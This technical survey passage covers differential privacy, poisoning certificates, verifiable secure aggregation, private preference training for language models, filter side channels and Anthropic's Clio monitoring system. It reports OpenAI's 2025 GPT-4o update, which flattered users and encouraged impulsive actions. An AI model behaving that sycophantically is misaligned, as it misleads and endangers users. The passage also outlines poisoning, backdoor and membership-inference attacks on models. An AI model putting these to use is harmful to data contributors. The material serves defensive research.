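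*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses differential privacy to give two kinds of certificate. One proves that a prediction stays the same under an attack, and the other limits how effective the attack can be. Suppose a hospital uses a differentially private method to train a model that chooses between two diagnoses. Without poisoning, 2% of the models this method could produce would misdiagnose a certain patient. The table shows how many poisoned users the method can tolerate before most models might be wrong, and how large the share of wrong models could become with one poisoned user.

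| User-level ε | Poisoned users tolerated | Largest share of wrong models with one poisoned user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 8 | 0 | almost 100% |

At the ε values of 26 to 40 in the CafCor experiments, such a certificate would give no meaningful guarantee. The filter and the noise might still stop an actual attack, but differential privacy wouldn't prove that.

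A smaller ε doesn't always give a better certificate. Suppose lowering ε from 1 to 0.5 adds so much noise that 15% of the models are wrong before any attack. The hospital can then tolerate only two poisoned users instead of three. In the 2022 paper's experiments, more privacy also put a tighter limit on an attack's effect but did not always increase the number of certified predictions.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the protection from differential privacy as statistical and limited to certain settings. A certificate based on differential privacy covers the models that training could produce as a group, but a hospital usually trains and uses only one, and that model may be wrong even if the certificate holds.

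The certificate also assumes that no client can send an update longer than the limit used to calculate the noise. A trusted server can enforce this limit by shortening long updates, but under secure aggregation the server can't see which updates are too long.

### Proofs that a hidden update is within bounds

Secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop clients from sending malformed updates, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Zero-knowledge proofs can fill this gap by letting a client prove a statement about its update without revealing anything else about it. The client first sends a commitment, an encoded version of the update that hides its values but prevents the client from changing them later. It then proves that the update's length is at most B. The server excludes clients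 whose proofs fail and learns only the sum of the remaining updates.

These proofs used to be slow because they required cryptographic work for every parameter. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, reduced the work with a random check. The client multiplies its update by each of 1,000 random vectors and proves that the results are small enough. Longer updates give larger results on average, so 1,000 results give a fairly accurate estimate of the update's length. For a model with 100,000 parameters, this took each client 9.3 seconds, compared with 261 to 1,536 seconds for three earlier systems. An update 20% over the length limit will very likely pass, but one 40% over will almost certainly fail.

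Later work has reduced the time that the server and clients spend waiting for each other. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) checks the length of each update exactly and also limits the size of every parameter's change. It needs three message exchanges per sum, while the best earlier system with the same protection needs 9 to 13. Fewer exchanges help when the clients are phones, because the server has to wait for slow devices at every exchange. In simulations with 1,000 clients, computing one sum took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the earlier system. As long as not too many clients are adversarial or drop out, adversarial clients can't stop the server from getting a result, and can affect it only by choosing their own updates within the permitted range.

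The checks can be much faster with several servers. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between servers that compute on encrypted updates, which stay private unless all the servers collude. The table compares the resources needed for one client in one round. The measurements were made on different computers, so small differences mean little.

| System | Servers | Check | Parameters | Client's computing time | Data sent by client |
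|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 | Length, slightly lenient | 100,000 | 9.3 s | 3.5 MB |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 | Length, slightly lenient | 1,000,000 | 79 s | 31 MB |
| Ma and colleagues | 1 | Length and each parameter | about 16,000 | 15 s | 0.66 MB |
| Kasyap and colleagues | 2 | Each parameter, relaxed | 500,000 | 0.7 s | 20 MB |

These systems suit small models. Ma and colleagues say that large language models are outside the scope of their system. They also doubt that one organization can credibly run several servers that don't share information, as the faster systems require.

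### How much a length limit protects

Limiting the length of each client's update slows an attack but may not stop it. If f of n clients are adversarial and no update may be longer than B, the adversarial clients can move the average by at most fB/n in one round. With 10 adversarial clients among 1,000 and B = 1, this is 0.01. But if they push in the same direction for 500 rounds, their contributions add up to 5, unless the honest clients' updates counteract them.

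Ma and colleagues call such limits a practical first line of defence. They cite a study of backdoor attacks that relied on unusually large updates, in which a limit that 90% of harmless updates met almost stopped the attacks. They accept that more sophisticated attacks can get past length limits. Hou and colleagues object that checking each update separately ignores how it compares with the others, so a client can stay below the limit and still plant a backdoor. Their system shows the server the sum of the updates and certain other totals, but nothing about any single client. These totals could include how many clients' updates would increase each parameter. If the updates were heavily split over a parameter, that might be a reason to change it more slowly.

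Comparing hidden updates directly is slow, because robust rules often need the distance between every pair of clients. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, report that one earlier private filter took about four hours (14,840 seconds) for a single round with 32 clients. Their method compresses each update into a much shorter list of random combinations of its parameters, which roughly preserves the distances. With n clients and d parameters, the amount of data exchanged between the two servers then grows with n² log n instead of n²d. The compression can let a harmful update through the filter, so the method also reduces the magnitude of the updates that remain.

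Kasyap and colleagues speed up such comparisons by multiplying all updates by the same secret number. This preserves their order and relative distances, so the servers can decrypt the multiplied differences and do the filtering without encryption. On a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was about 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when up to 40% of clients were adversarial. The amount of communication depends heavily on the filtering rule. With 200 clients and 100,000 parameters, comparing all pairs of clients required 26 GB, while comparing each client with a trusted reference update required 0.5 GB.

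It is less clear how private this method is. When it uses a trimmed mean, the servers see every difference between two clients' parameters, multiplied by the same unknown number, so they learn how the differences compare with one another. To check each other's work, the servers also hold g^u for each parameter u in a client's update. Zhu and colleagues warn, in discussing another system, that u is easy to recover from g^u when u is a short number, as it usually is in model updates. With 16-bit numbers, a server would have to try at most 65,536 values. If the same weakness applies to PRoVeFL, its servers could read the updates that the encryption is meant to hide.

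The clients may also distrust the server's filtering. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) let the server prove to the public that it applied the agreed filter correctly. The proof hides the updates and the number of clients that the filter rejected. The average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4%. But the server itself sees every update. The researchers leave hiding updates from the server to future work because they consider solving all three problems at once too much for one article.

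### Adding differential privacy to secure aggregation

Secure aggregation doesn't provide differential privacy, because the server still learns the exact sum of the updates. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that a server can infer a client's data from the sums over many rounds if different clients take part each time. The clients can prevent this by each adding a small amount of noise, so that the sum contains as much noise as central DP requires. Adversarial clients may leave out their share, so the honest clients have to add enough to make up for it. With 10 adversarial clients among 100, the variance of each honest client's noise has to be about 11% higher.

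However, this noise can make a length limit almost useless. Suppose 100 clients train a model with a million parameters, and each update can have a length of at most C before noise is added. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ in a single round, each client has to add noise with a standard deviation of about C to every parameter. The noise alone has a length of about 1,000C, because its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If the proof covers only the noisy update, the limit has to be about 1,000 times higher than without noise. To keep the limit at C, clients would have to prove that the original update was short enough and, separately, that they generated the noise correctly.

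## Language models trained on user conversations

A company that runs a chatbot usually keeps its users' conversations on its own servers, so it can train on them without federated learning. But nobody can write a large language model's safety limit as an inequality, as one can for a dose of at most 15 mg, so developers have to test how the model behaves. Some of that behaviour comes from what users wrote and which answers they liked.

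### How conversations become training data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers usually train the model next to imitate good answers, and then people compare two answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one, especially when the aim is politeness or harmlessness. Each comparison produces a preference pair, made up of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

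User data can enter at any of these stages. Conversations can supply prompts or examples to imitate. Users can also rate an answer with "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", and when they choose between two answers, their choice gives a preference pair.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

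Pr(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, raters should prefer it 73% of the time, or 88% if the gap is two points. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to write answers that score high because of errors in the reward model.

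Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For each pair, let g_w be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and g_l the increase for the rejected answer. DPO minimizes −log σ(β(g_w − g_l)), where the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

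Company terms determine whose conversations can be used for training, and they change often. In late 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it did not train on data from its business products or programming interface by default. If a user who had opted out rated an answer, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. Under its consumer terms of August 2025, Anthropic asked users to choose whether it could train on their chats. It kept chats for up to five years if the user agreed, and otherwise normally deleted them within 30 days. Google used Gemini chats to improve its models if the user's activity setting was on, which was the default for adults. These terms let users refuse, but did not promise differential privacy to users whose chats were used for training.

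### When users reward the wrong behaviour

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

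Differential privacy would probably not have prevented this, because it limits each user's influence but preserves preferences that many users share, including harmful ones. Suppose a million users each compare a flattering answer with a frank one, and 55% choose flattery. Even under local differential privacy with ε = 1, the company could estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points. Privacy noise can also hide rare, serious failures. If the same million users reported, under the same protection, whether the chatbot had told them to stop taking a medicine, and three said yes, the noise in the estimated count would have a standard deviation of about 960, which is too large for the company to detect the three reports.

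### What safety tests can show

The safety evidence for chatbots consists of test results. Developers count how often a model gives dangerous answers to test prompts, or have people or another model compare its answers with those of an earlier version. Researchers also measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to the less harmful of two prepared answers. This measure takes little compute, but it doesn't show how often the model's own answers would be harmful.

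A confidence bound from the earlier statistical tests can still apply to the rate of dangerous answers. Suppose a company draws 10,000 prompts at random from recent conversations with different users, and graders find no dangerous answers. The company can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.03%. With 100 million prompts a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily.

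If the company publishes the bound with central DP at ε = 1, the noisy count could be zero even if there were two failures. Allowing for this raises the bound to about 0.07%. Noise has a larger effect here than in the test of a 5% failure limit because a few extra failures make a large difference when failures are this rare.

The bound applies only to the tested model, so the company has to repeat the test after every update. It covers only prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for prompts that cause failures. It also covers only failures that the graders recognize, so the test would have missed GPT-4o's flattery if the graders had looked only for dangerous instructions.

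Privacy guarantees carry over to language models more easily than safety guarantees do, because privacy guarantees depend on how developers train the model, not on how it behaves. DP-SGD protects training records in a language model just as it does in an image classifier. The robustness certificates used for image classifiers are much less useful for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt.

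### How attackers can infer preference data

DPO increases g_w − g_l for the pairs in its training data. An attacker who can see the probabilities a model gives to texts of the attacker's choice, before and after training, can calculate this difference for any pair. If the difference is unusually large, the pair was probably in the training data.

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tested a version of this attack on Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small model from Google. When they trained it without privacy protection, a random training pair scored higher than a random unused pair 80% of the time. This percentage is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) found AUCs of 65% to 74% for three models with two to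 eight billion parameters.

An attacker who knows the prompt and both answers may also try to find out which answer the person preferred. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, measured how much a model's training helps such an attacker. An attacker can guess many preferences from common sense, and a well-trained model makes better guesses even about people outside its training data. They therefore subtracted the improvement on new pairs from the improvement on training pairs. After this subtraction, ordinary DPO still gave the attacker an extra 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on the training pairs, which suggests that the model had memorized some people's choices.

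### Hiding only the preference

Private training methods differ in what they hide. PrivDPO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, hides only which answer a person preferred. That may be enough when people compare summaries of public Reddit posts, but it is not enough for a conversation about someone's illness, because the prompt itself is private.

PrivDPO uses the fact that a person's choice affects each DPO update through a single number. For a given pair, the update moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ψ = σ(−β(g_w − g_l)), in a direction that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. At the start of training, ψ is 0.5, and it shrinks as the model learns the preference. If the person had chosen the other answer, the update would lie along the same line, with ψ − 1 in place of ψ. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

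- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 0.5 and ψ = 0.5, these values are 2.04 and −2.04, with probabilities of 62% and 38%. Each step is about four times its normal size, and 38% of steps go in the wrong direction, but the average is still 0.5. If the person had made the opposite choice, the two probabilities would be swapped, so the probability of each value would change by a factor of e^ε, the most that pure DP allows.

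PrivDPO is mathematically equivalent to randomized response with a correction for false answers, like the one in the local test of the dosing app. Users could therefore flip their own choices at random before sending them, and the company could calculate the same kind of update without learning the true choices. It could also make several passes through the flipped choices without further privacy loss. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the company adds new randomness in each pass, so the privacy losses add up.

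*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) found that such flipping reduces the effective number of comparisons by the same factor as in the dosing test, which is 4.7 at ε = 1. Anthropic-HH, a public dataset that people labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 161,000 comparisons. These would be equivalent to about 34,000 unflipped comparisons at ε = 1 and 9,700 at ε = 0.5. The paper also proved that no method that randomizes each choice locally can improve on the resulting error rate, except by constant or logarithmic factors.

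PrivDPO nevertheless performed fairly well on Anthropic-HH. The table shows accuracy, which here means the share of test pairs for which training favoured the answer that people preferred.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected randomized response, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
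| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

PrivDPO reached 65.2% at ε = 0.5 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 55.5% for uncorrected randomized response. At the same ε, the attacker's extra accuracy on training pairs fell below one percentage point on all three datasets.

The safety of the private models is less clear. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare answers from the three smaller models. At ε = 0.5, it chose the PrivDPO model's answers over the ordinary DPO model's in 40% to 49% of cases. But it judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so greater helpfulness could have offset more harmful answers.

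### Protecting the whole record

A company can protect the prompt and the answers as well as the choice by training the whole model with DP-SGD. When Jiang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was only 55% even at ε = 16, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only when they train the reward model. They keep a public language model fixed and use its internal representation of each answer as a list of d features. Private training then only has to learn a weight for each feature. The public model generates N candidate answers to a prompt, and the private reward model selects the one with the highest score. This step is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

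For a linear reward model, Cho and Sun proved that the loss compared with the best policy is at most of order

η(d/n + d/(n²ε²)),

ignoring logarithms. Here n is the number of comparisons, and η controls how far the policy may move from the public model. The second term is the cost of privacy. With 32,000 comparisons at ε = 0.5, it is only 1/8,000 of the first. By contrast, randomizing every choice locally at ε = 0.5 makes the data worth 17 times less. Protecting the whole record can therefore cost less accuracy than protecting only the choice, if users trust the company to add the noise centrally and the private part of the model is simple.

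Cho and Sun used the public model Gemma-2B-IT and 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. Their reward model scored the human-preferred answer higher in 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that trained the language model itself with DP scored between 52% and 53%. This comparison is uneven because Cho and Sun judged the other methods by the total log-probability of each answer, which tends to be higher for shorter answers. The small improvement from ε = 0.5 to ε = 2 suggests that the fixed features limited accuracy more than the noise did, as Cho and Sun also conclude.

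Cho and Sun's simulations show a possible safety advantage for their method. With 1,000 comparisons at ε = 1 and a strong penalty for leaving the starting policy, private DPO made the policy much worse, leaving it 4.8 times as far from the best policy as it was at the start. Cho and Sun's method ended at 0.43 times the original distance. With only 100 comparisons and a weak penalty, however, private DPO did better. This matters for safety because a company usually starts from a model that has already learned to refuse many dangerous requests, and noisy training could undo that.

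The reward model can choose only from the answers the public model generates, so even a perfect reward model needs enough candidates. In one example from Cho and Sun's paper, a user asks for an executive's phone number. The system chose an answer with an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more. If each candidate has a one-in-five chance of being a refusal, four candidates contain none 41% of the time, while 32 contain none only 0.08% of the time. The example covers a single prompt, and Cho and Sun do not measure how often the system protects personal details overall.

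Gao and Yang's method, DPPrefSyn, produces artificial preference pairs that a company can use to train any number of models:

1. Represent each answer, together with its prompt, as a list of numbers, and subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's.
2. Privately compress these differences to 20 dimensions and sort them into five groups with similar tastes.
3. Train a small reward model for each group with DP-SGD.
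4. Have a public language model write five answers to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, pick one of the reward models at random and use its favourite and least favourite answers as a new pair.

On Anthropic-HH, a Pythia-2.8B model trained on these pairs at ε = 0.5 produced answers that GPT-4o preferred to the human-approved ones 55% of the time, compared with 39% for training on the real pairs without privacy. Privacy noise can't have improved the model, so the improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as the public model's better answers. Most of the improvement came from imitating the favourite answers, which alone gave 54.9%. Learning from the comparisons added 0.2 points.

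The choice of public model also had a large effect in tests on another dataset, OpenAssistant. At ε = 4, a Qwen-3-4B model won 87% of comparisons when a related Qwen model wrote the artificial answers, but only 52% when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them. Training on the real pairs without privacy gave 59%. Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn still beat training on the real pairs when both methods used the same prompts or the same source of answers.

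The attack on training pairs had an AUC of about 51% against DPPrefSyn at ε = 4, compared with 62% to 70% against models trained on the real pairs with DP-SGD. But DPPrefSyn resisted the attack equally well without privacy noise, so the protection came from replacing the real pairs. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the small values of ε suggest, because Gao and Yang set δ to one divided by the number of records, which would allow a method to publish one randomly chosen record in full.

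*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private version of AdamW, a common training algorithm, almost eliminates the loss in performance from adding privacy. With DPO on LLaMA-8B, the average reward score was 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy. These results deserve little weight because the score was higher at ε = 0, where the model can't learn anything from the data, than at ε = 1, and some figures in the text differ from those in the tables.

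### Protecting everything from one user

None of these guarantees covers everything one person contributed. If a user made ten comparisons, PrivDPO's ε of 0.5 per choice becomes 5 for all ten together. For Cho and Sun's method at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, ten records from one user would have a joint ε of 5 and δ of 0.002.

Gao and Yang describe a 2025 method, AUP-RLHF, that protects all of a user's choices together but not the prompts or answers. Its developers tested it on summarization and on writing text with a given sentiment, neither of which measures safety. Jiang and colleagues leave user-level protection for PrivDPO to future work.

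Cho and Sun's formula suggests that protecting whole users may add little error. If each user contributes ten records, a record-level ε of 0.1 gives a user-level ε of 1. With 32,000 records, the privacy term would be only 1/320 of the ordinary error term, though the formula assumes independent records and leaves out constants. The company would also have to cap the number of records per user.

The table compares the formal methods. The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

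| Work | What it protects | Model | ε | Score | Score without privacy | Separate safety score in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One choice | Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 63.6% accuracy | 64.8% | No |
| Cho and Sun | One record | Gemma-2B-IT | 0.5 | 58.9% accuracy | Not given | No |
| Gao and Yang | One record | Pythia-2.8B | 0.5 | 55.1% win rate | 57.5% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | One record | LLaMA-8B | 3 | 1.88 reward | 1.87 | No |

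### Measuring safety separately from helpfulness

In an August 2026 study, Yang and colleagues tested whether a model leaks less if its training includes examples of keeping secrets, and they reported helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They started with 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic-HH, then added different numbers of artificial privacy pairs. In each privacy pair, the preferred answer withholds an invented personal identifier and the rejected one reveals it. For each mixture, they trained a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters five times and Gemma 2 2B-IT three times, with 100 training steps per run.

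| Privacy pairs added | Helpfulness, 270M | Harmlessness, 270M | Helpfulness, 2B | Harmlessness, 2B | Attack AUC, all pairs, 2B | Attack AUC, helpfulness pairs only, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | 46.1% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 80% | 82% |
| 269 | 58.0% | 44.1% | 61.6% | 43.1% | 61% | 66% |
| 538 | 58.0% | 43.6% | 60.9% | 43.1% | 63% | 77% |
| 1,076 | 58.8% | 42.7% | 59.8% | 48.9% | 60% | 81% |

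In the smaller model, harmlessness fell as the number of privacy pairs rose, while helpfulness stayed about the same, a difference that a single combined score could have hidden. But the fall was only about five of the 150 test pairs, and the larger model shows no steady decline. The larger model's increase to 48.9% is also uncertain, because results varied by about seven points between runs. Every harmlessness score is below 50%, so every model favoured the more harmful answer more than half the time. One possible reason for the smaller model's decline is that harmlessness pairs fell from half of the training data to a quarter, while the number of training steps stayed the same.

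The pairs from real people were no better protected against the attack than before, even though the overall AUC fell from 80% to 60% with 1,076 privacy pairs. The AUC was still 81% for both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The overall figure fell because the attack could hardly distinguish the artificial privacy pairs used in training from those left out. The privacy pairs are all similar, so training on some of them probably changed the model's response to the rest.

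Yang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the invented identifiers. The average log-probability per token, a word or part of a word, fell from −7.3 to −31.9 in the larger model. They treat a lower value as a sign of less memorization, but the model with no privacy pairs had never seen these identifiers, so it couldn't have memorized them. The other models had been trained to avoid these identifiers, and an unusually low probability could even reveal that an identifier was in the training data. Testing identifiers that were absent from training would show whether the models had learned to protect private information in general. Yang and colleagues say that their method offers no formal privacy guarantee and doesn't prove that attackers can't extract data.

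### Learning from a few reports

Group privacy limits what a chatbot can learn from a few reports, just as it made it hard for a private app to raise an alarm over three severe reactions. Suppose a chatbot fails to warn about a dangerous combination of two drugs, and three users report it. Without their reports, the trained model would give the warning with a probability of 0.1%. Under pure user-level DP with ε = 1, the three reports can raise this probability at most about 20-fold, to 2%. At least seven users would have to report the problem to raise it to 90%, and a practical method might need many more.

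The limit loosens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3, three users could multiply the probability by up to 8,100, so the guarantee no longer rules out a full correction. At ε = 8, it doesn't rule one out even for a single user. Differential privacy then no longer prevents the model from learning the warning, though the model still might not learn it. It also doesn't prevent three malicious users from teaching the model something dangerous, and it doesn't protect the privacy of the three who reported the problem very well.

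Companies can avoid this limit by teaching important safety behaviour with data that doesn't come from private conversations. Pharmacists could write a thousand examples of the correct warning, or a language model could generate them from a public list of drug interactions. Training on these examples uses none of the users' privacy budget, so the company can repeat them as often as necessary. It can then use the private ratings for matters on which many users agree, such as tone and length. Artificial data made from private conversations is still subject to the limit. DPPrefSyn's pairs, for example, inherit the privacy guarantee of the reward models that selected them, which restricts how much a few users can change the pairs.

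The privacy guarantee also depends on why the company writes the new examples. If its staff read three private chats and then asked pharmacists to write a thousand examples about that drug combination, the new data would depend on those chats, and the stated ε would no longer cover everything the model reveals about the three users. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to find the problem another way, such as through its own tests or public medical sources. It could also ask users who report a danger for permission to use their reports outside the private training process.

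## Filters and monitoring in deployed systems

DP-SGD can protect the conversations that a company uses to train a chatbot, but the proof covers only the trained model. A deployed chatbot also has software that cleans the training data, blocks some answers and looks for abuse. Post-processing preserves a privacy guarantee only if it doesn't use the private data again, and many of these safeguards do use it. A filter may compare an answer with the training text, or one user's request with everyone else's. People who can observe what the filter does may learn something about that data.

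*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) examines such leaks at four points: training data filtering, input preparation, output filtering and user query filtering.

### What each filter revealed

Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, because models tend to memorize text that appears many times. Whether a record stays then depends on whether someone else contributed a similar one. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who could add a few records to the training data. When the filter deleted every copy of a duplicated image, the attacker identified 98% of the targeted training images and wrongly flagged 0.01% of images that were not in the training data. Without the filter, the best attack identified 6.3% at the same error rate. When the filter kept one copy, the attacker identified 41% if the filter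 removed only exact duplicates and 90% if it also removed near-duplicates.

Defences against poisoning can leak private information in a similar way. FoolsGold, a filter for federated learning, reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other, since colluding attackers often send similar updates. In a small simulation with five ordinary clients, an attacker who exploited this filter was right 85% of the time about whether a particular client was taking part, compared with 67.5% for an attacker who didn't.

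Language models also need a tokenizer, which divides text into words and parts of words. Developers build its vocabulary from a large body of text, and an unusual string that appears often enough gets its own entry. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered the whole vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by observing how the model handled long inputs. The vocabulary included several Reddit usernames. The attack took about 820 million queries and did no harm, because the vocabulary was already public. But a tokenizer built from medical records could reveal rare words from them, even if the developers then trained the model with DP-SGD.

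Output filters that block any answer repeating a passage from the training data can reveal what that data contains. If a system with such a filter produces a passage, that passage can't have been in the data, but if it blocks one that the model would otherwise have produced, that passage almost certainly was. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a filter of this kind, and Debenedetti and colleagues used it to estimate that the company had last collected training data in October 2021.

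They also simulated a filter on GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and extracted about 90% of 1,000 secret cryptographic keys, using about 340,000 queries on average. They had put the keys only in the filter's list of blocked text and had never trained the models on them, so the leak came from the filter, not from memorization by the models.

Query filters can expose people whose data was never used for training. Attackers often submit many similar versions of an image to find one that fools a classifier. One defence stores all users' queries and rejects any new query that closely resembles an earlier one. A rejection therefore shows that someone has probably submitted a similar image before. In a test with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, the attacker told the two groups apart without error. If a medical app used this defence, someone with a copy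 of a patient's photograph could find out whether the patient had uploaded it. Comparing each query only with the same user's earlier ones would prevent this, but an attacker could then avoid detection by using several accounts.

### Why the stated ε no longer holds

The privacy proof for DP-SGD compares two training sets that differ in one record. If the developers remove duplicates before training, the proof compares the filtered sets. But one person's record can determine whether the filter keeps many other records, so two datasets that differ in one record before filtering may differ in hundreds afterwards.

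In an experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, two datasets differed in one image before filtering and in 256 images afterwards. They trained networks with DP-SGD on both filtered datasets and measured how well an attacker could tell the networks apart. For stated ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, the true ε of the whole system was at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. DP-SGD worked correctly, but its guarantee applied to the filtered data and not to the people who had contributed the original records.

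Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in is usually worse. If a record appears ten times, a record-level ε of 1 becomes 10 under group privacy, even if no attacker has planted any data.

A filter that blocks memorized text has a more basic conflict with differential privacy. A rule that the system must never output a passage from its training data is a hard limit. As with other hard limits, differential privacy would then require the system to output a passage with probability at most δ even if the passage was not in the data, so the system would have to withhold nearly everything it was likely to produce. A filter that checks only public text, such as published books, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on private records.

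### Repairs for duplicate removal

One repair is to include the filter in the privacy calculation. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) does this for several common ways of preparing data. In a simple case with Laplace noise, removing near-duplicates raises ε to ε(1 + p), where p is twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. If the largest group has ten records, a stated ε of 0.5 becomes 10.5. Hu and colleagues call such increases minimal because they don't grow with the dataset, but this one would make most guarantees meaningless. In the worst case, one record can affect all the others, and the guarantee is no better than group privacy for the whole dataset.

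Replacing near-duplicates with their average weakens the privacy guarantee much less. If every data point has length at most 1 and near-duplicates lie within 0.01 of the centre of their group, the same ε of 0.5 rises only to 0.6. This method suits repeated measurements, but it doesn't solve memorization, because the copies stay in the data.

Both calculations assume a limit on the size of the groups, but a private test can make the guarantee hold for every dataset. The test computes how many records would have to change before the data violated this assumption, adds noise to that number, and allows training only if the result is large enough (above 12 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵). Hu and colleagues worked out the details for another kind of preprocessing and say that the same approach applies to other combinations. The test uses some of the privacy budget, and an attacker who planted enough near-duplicates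 might be able to prevent training.

A simpler option for a company that trains with user-level DP is to remove duplicates only within each user's own records. One user's data then can't affect which of another user's records remain, so the guarantee still holds. But text that many users have copied, such as a popular prompt, stays in the data.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having query filters wait for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one. Waiting would make a single earlier query harder to detect, but would also give attackers more attempts.

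### Clio and the search for misuse

Filters catch problems that developers already know about. To find new kinds of misuse, a company has to look at what people actually do with its chatbot, and their conversations often contain health problems, business plans and other secrets. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its chatbot Claude without having staff read them. It works in four steps:

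1. A language model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. An algorithm groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A language model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
4. A language model checks the descriptions and removes groups that still reveal private information.

Clio reproduced the known mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions when they audited 5,000 real conversations. They considered differential privacy too difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, so Clio has no formal privacy guarantee.

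Anthropic reports several uses of Clio for safety. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but they were part of a spam operation, and the company removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after it released a model that could operate a computer.

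Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's automatic safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed their characters' strength. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

For this safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. The privacy results therefore don't apply to the safety uses. Even without those restrictions, Clio isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, according to Tamkin and colleagues, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

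### What the summaries can reveal

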